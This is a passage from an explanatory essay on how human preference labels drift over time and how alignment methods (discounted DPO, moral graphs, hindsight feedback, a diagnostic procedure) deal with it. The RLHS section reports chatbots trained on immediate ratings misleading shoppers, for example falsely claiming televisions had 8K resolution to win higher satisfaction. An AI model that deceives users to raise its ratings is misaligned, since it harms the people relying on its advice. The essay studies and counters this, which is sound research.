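where $d$ is the number of parameters that describe people's preferences and $B$ is an upper limit on how far those parameters move in total over $T$ steps. With 8 parameters and 100 steps, a limit of 8 gives a discount factor of 0.9, and a limit of 32 gives 0.8. The rule requires the developer to know $B$ in advance, which is hard for someone who doesn't yet know whether preferences have moved at all.

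Drift also makes data less useful. The researchers prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. This limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. For standard methods with fixed preferences, the limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root, so halving it takes four times as much.

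### How well discounting works

Son and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 2 with drift they created themselves. In one experiment, they blended survey answers from the United States into answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 steps. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to each prompt, so the model could learn the trend itself, made little difference.

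In other experiments, one automatic scorer supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied them afterward. Discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When it reversed 70% of them or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. They also did equally well when there was no drift, so discounting seems to do little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

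In one set of experiments, though, the researchers used the date of the switch to set the discount factor. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. A developer with real data wouldn't know that date. This is less of a problem because a fixed factor of 0.95 worked in the other language-model experiments, and accuracy in a simpler simulation was about the same for any factor from 0.5 to 0.9.

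A bigger limitation is that the newest preferences were correct by design, because the researchers used them to label the test questions. In one experiment, the labels changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. If they had changed in the other direction, the same test would have counted a model as successful for no longer favoring safe responses. Son and colleagues openly treat present preferences as the most important, and compare this to the privileged objective that Carroll and colleagues describe. Their results show that discounting older feedback can recover recent preferences, but they can't show that recent preferences are better.

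Later work has mostly looked for other ways to keep up with change. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) switched the kind of data every 500 training steps and found that its scorer could follow. It warns that a fixed scorer may fail after preferences shift, while one that keeps adapting may become unstable. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that adjusts to new people without retraining, using examples of their choices and how long they took to make them. Response times can help show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. *Controllable AI* (2026) compares drift to a reward going stale, and points out that the usual penalty for straying from the starting model doesn't repair a stale reward. This work helps developers who already want to follow the change.

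### Twelve months of labels

Suppose a developer collects preference labels in twelve equal monthly batches. X gets 70% of the labels in each of the first nine months and 30% in each of the last three. The developer gives older labels less weight and adds up the weighted labels.

| Monthly discount factor | Weight on the last three months | Share preferring X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 25% | 60% | X |
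| 0.9 | 38% | 55% | X |
| 0.7 | 67% | 43% | Y |

The winner changes when the discount factor falls below about 0.82. Someone who picks 0.7 because it worked on another project has decided that the model should write like Y, perhaps without noticing. Discounting also reduces precision, so with a factor of 0.7, the year of labels gives about as precise an estimate as five and a half months of equally weighted ones.

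Whether 0.7 is a good choice depends on why the labels changed, because recency alone doesn't show that raters were better informed. If raters learned in October that lenders charge fees, even 0.7 gives the uninformed labels too much influence on loan questions. If the developer switched to an agency whose raters like long answers, the last three months of labels reflect different people's preferences, and the developer has to decide which group represents the users. If the October raters were rushing to meet a quota, the older labels are better and discounting them makes things worse.

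Discounting feedback by age makes the most sense when the world changes steadily and old answers become outdated, as with questions about current officeholders. Even then, finding the affected prompts and collecting new labels for them would be more accurate, because discounting by age also reduces the weight of labels that are still valid, such as those for good explanations of long division.

### Asking whether a change was a gain

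A developer could instead ask people whether a particular change was an improvement. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a method around this question. They object to averaging people's values because people learn what matters as they face new situations, and an average would discard what the wisest have learned.

They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone advising a friend might look for chances to let the friend make up her own mind. A new value is wiser than an old one in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters.

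The researchers tried the method with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

1. Each person picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the person about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she answered with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself or about someone she admired.
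3. GPT-4 summarized her value on a card, which she could edit until it was right.
4. She read three stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and said whether each person had become wiser. She could answer yes, no or not sure.

When most people agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the first to the second. The resulting moral graph has 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and C wiser than A, C also gains from the support for A.

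The process took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% of participants felt that it represented them well, and a similar share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the researchers looked at 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose toward the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging if the goal is to find experienced judges without choosing them in advance, although the result covers only one value on one question.

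Most participants were not experienced judges. They approved of moves from one value to another that they had read about but hadn't made, so their verdicts depended on stories written by GPT-4. The model grouped values that might be wiser versions of one another, identified what the new value clarified about the old one, and then wrote a story designed to make the move look like a plausible gain. Participants may have been judging how persuasive GPT-4's stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

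The graph contained only one small loop in which the judgments went in a circle. This consistency might mean that people were tracking something real, or that GPT-4 always argued in the direction it favored. A fairer test would have GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories for the move from A to B and the move from B to A, and show each to different people at random. If both moves won approval about equally often, the stories would be causing the approval. Nielsen and Rehbeck made a similar check when they offered people the opposite of each rule of choice.

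With that safeguard, the method could help with the loan rater. One story might describe someone who used to value answers she could read in ten seconds and now looks for costs a borrower might miss. Another might describe someone who has come to value length. People could probably explain what the first person had learned, but would find this harder for the second. Their approval still wouldn't show that longer answers help borrowers.

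### Feedback after the consequences

To find out what helps borrowers, a developer can wait until people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this removes a temptation that immediate feedback creates. Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict its results, and the AI's own words influence her prediction. If $U(s)$ is how well things go for her when the world is in state $s$, an immediate rating reflects roughly

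$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid z)}[U(s)]$$

where $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation and $b$ is what she then believes about the world. An AI can raise this number by making her too optimistic. A rating with hindsight replaces $b$ with an outcome drawn independently of what the AI told her, so exaggeration no longer pays.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the customer would do and what would happen next, and they show the result to the evaluator. The simulation may be wrong, but the AI in training can't make it more favorable by lying to the customer.

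In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper who needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A larger language model played the shopper and judged the conversations, which produced 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the shopper's actual results got worse. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training with hindsight, the chatbot said truthfully that none of the televisions had it.

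The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item. The table also gives a score for the purchase, which is −1 for an item that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

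| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The second ratings deserve more trust because we know that, between the two, people learned whether the television had the feature they needed.

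The purchases were imaginary, and each had one clear requirement that an item either met or didn't. Few decisions are that simple, and Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also helps only with the parts of a judgment that depend on outcomes.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a way to collect people's later judgments of chatbot answers during everyday life. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE, which asks a user to rate a chatbot's answer after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. If she later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the old exchange and asks whether she would now rate the answer differently.

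Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 of those cases, falling in 32. Accuracy ratings changed in 23, falling in 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested five ratings and many of the conversations came from the same person.

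The users' explanations are more informative than the averages. One user had good reason to lower her rating, because she had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them told her it had been repealed. Another said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so the study may have changed how she judged it.

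The researchers admit that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose an AI advises someone to buy a cheap, non-refundable train ticket because her plans have only a 5% chance of changing. If they do change, she may call the advice bad, although it was good given what anyone knew at the time. A developer who trained on many ratings like hers would get an overcautious model. Averaging over many users would help if the people whose plans didn't change also rated the advice. With simulated hindsight, the developer can show an evaluator several possible outcomes in proportion to their probability.

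### The reasons behind a choice

Later ratings are also easier to interpret if the developer knows what the rater was trying to judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of choices alone is a poor guide to what someone would endorse in a new situation. They suggest modeling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other if she can, and then chooses.

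For the loan answers, the standards might be completeness and ease of reading. In January the rater might give X and Y the same score for completeness because she doesn't know what the question about the fee is for, and by June she might give Y a much higher score. Her evaluation of the answers has then changed, and a developer can check whether she is right. Alternatively, her scores might stay the same while completeness comes to count for more in her choice. No fact about X or Y would explain that, and it looks more like a change of taste. A single click on Y doesn't record her scores or how much each standard counts in her choice.

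Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the stages from choices is difficult because many combinations of standards and weights lead to the same choice. Asking raters for separate scores is simpler, but they may adjust the scores to justify a choice they have already made.

The paper also proposes a different training target, the standards that suit an assistant's role. The people the assistant affects should negotiate these standards, and raters' choices are only data for learning them. On this view, a rater's growing taste for long answers isn't by itself a reason to change the assistant. Standards can change too, but if the developer writes them down, there is a record of when they changed, who changed them and why. Negotiated standards can still be wrong, and they won't cover every case, so developers will still need raters.

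### A procedure for diagnosing drift

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence so far. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. **Date every judgment.** Store it with an anonymous code for the rater, the version of the instructions, the tools she could use and the models that wrote the outputs.
2. **Record what the rater had seen.** A count of earlier tasks is a start, but the developer also needs to know whether most of the good answers she read were long, and whether she saw a reward model's suggestions.
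3. **Repeat fixed items.** Mix the same few hundred pairs into the work every month, including some in which the longer answer adds only padding. A shift on these pairs can't come from better models. Repeating some pairs within the same week measures noise.
4. **Keep a group of fresh raters.** Recruit everyone in January, but choose some at random to start later. This makes the new raters comparable with the experienced ones.
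5. **Measure outcomes separately.** Follow up a sample of users who received different answers at random, and keep the results away from the raters.
6. **Choose a weighting last.** Different causes call for different corrections, and some need no discount at all.

Suppose 70% of the original raters preferred X on a fixed set of loan questions in January, and only 30% of them do in June. Fresh raters answer the same questions in June under the same instructions, and 65% prefer X. So about 35 points of the 40-point drop are related to the months of rating. The developer then gives another fresh group a note about repayment fees, and 40% of them prefer X. Information about fees is therefore enough to produce 25 of the 35 points. Habit, a change of taste or something the note didn't convey could explain the other 10.

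These numbers are invented. With 400 independent judgments in each group, the standard error of each share is about 2.3 points, so the 5-point difference could be chance. Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. Some of the original raters will have quit by June, so the developer should compare only people who answered in both months, though those who stayed may differ from those who quit.

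The right weighting depends on what caused the drift. If the mix of raters changed, the developer can weight the groups to match the intended users and ignore the labels' dates. If the instructions changed, raters gave some of the old labels in answer to a different question, and those need replacing. Labels for outputs from weaker models can stay, because they are still evidence about those outputs. If raters learned a fact, the developer can tell new raters about it and relabel the prompts where it matters. If the drift is noise, the developer can average the labels. If long exposure made people worse judges, new raters' labels deserve more weight than experienced raters' recent ones.

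The rater who preferred X in January and Y in June saw the same pair under the same instructions both times, so neither better models nor a new task explains the switch. The developer shows her the pair again a week later and she picks Y again, which makes a slip in June less likely, though her January answer could still have been one. She says X leaves out the fee. New raters who read the note about fees tend to switch as well, and borrowers who received Y paid fewer unexpected fees. For this pair, the developer should rely mainly on her June judgment.

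Her records may also show that she picked the shorter answer on the padded pairs in January and picks the longer one now. Her January judgments are the better guide on those pairs, because she can't name anything useful that the extra paragraphs add, and users who received them did no better. Over the same five months she has become better at judging missing facts but worse at judging padding, so discounting her judgments by date can't correct for both changes.
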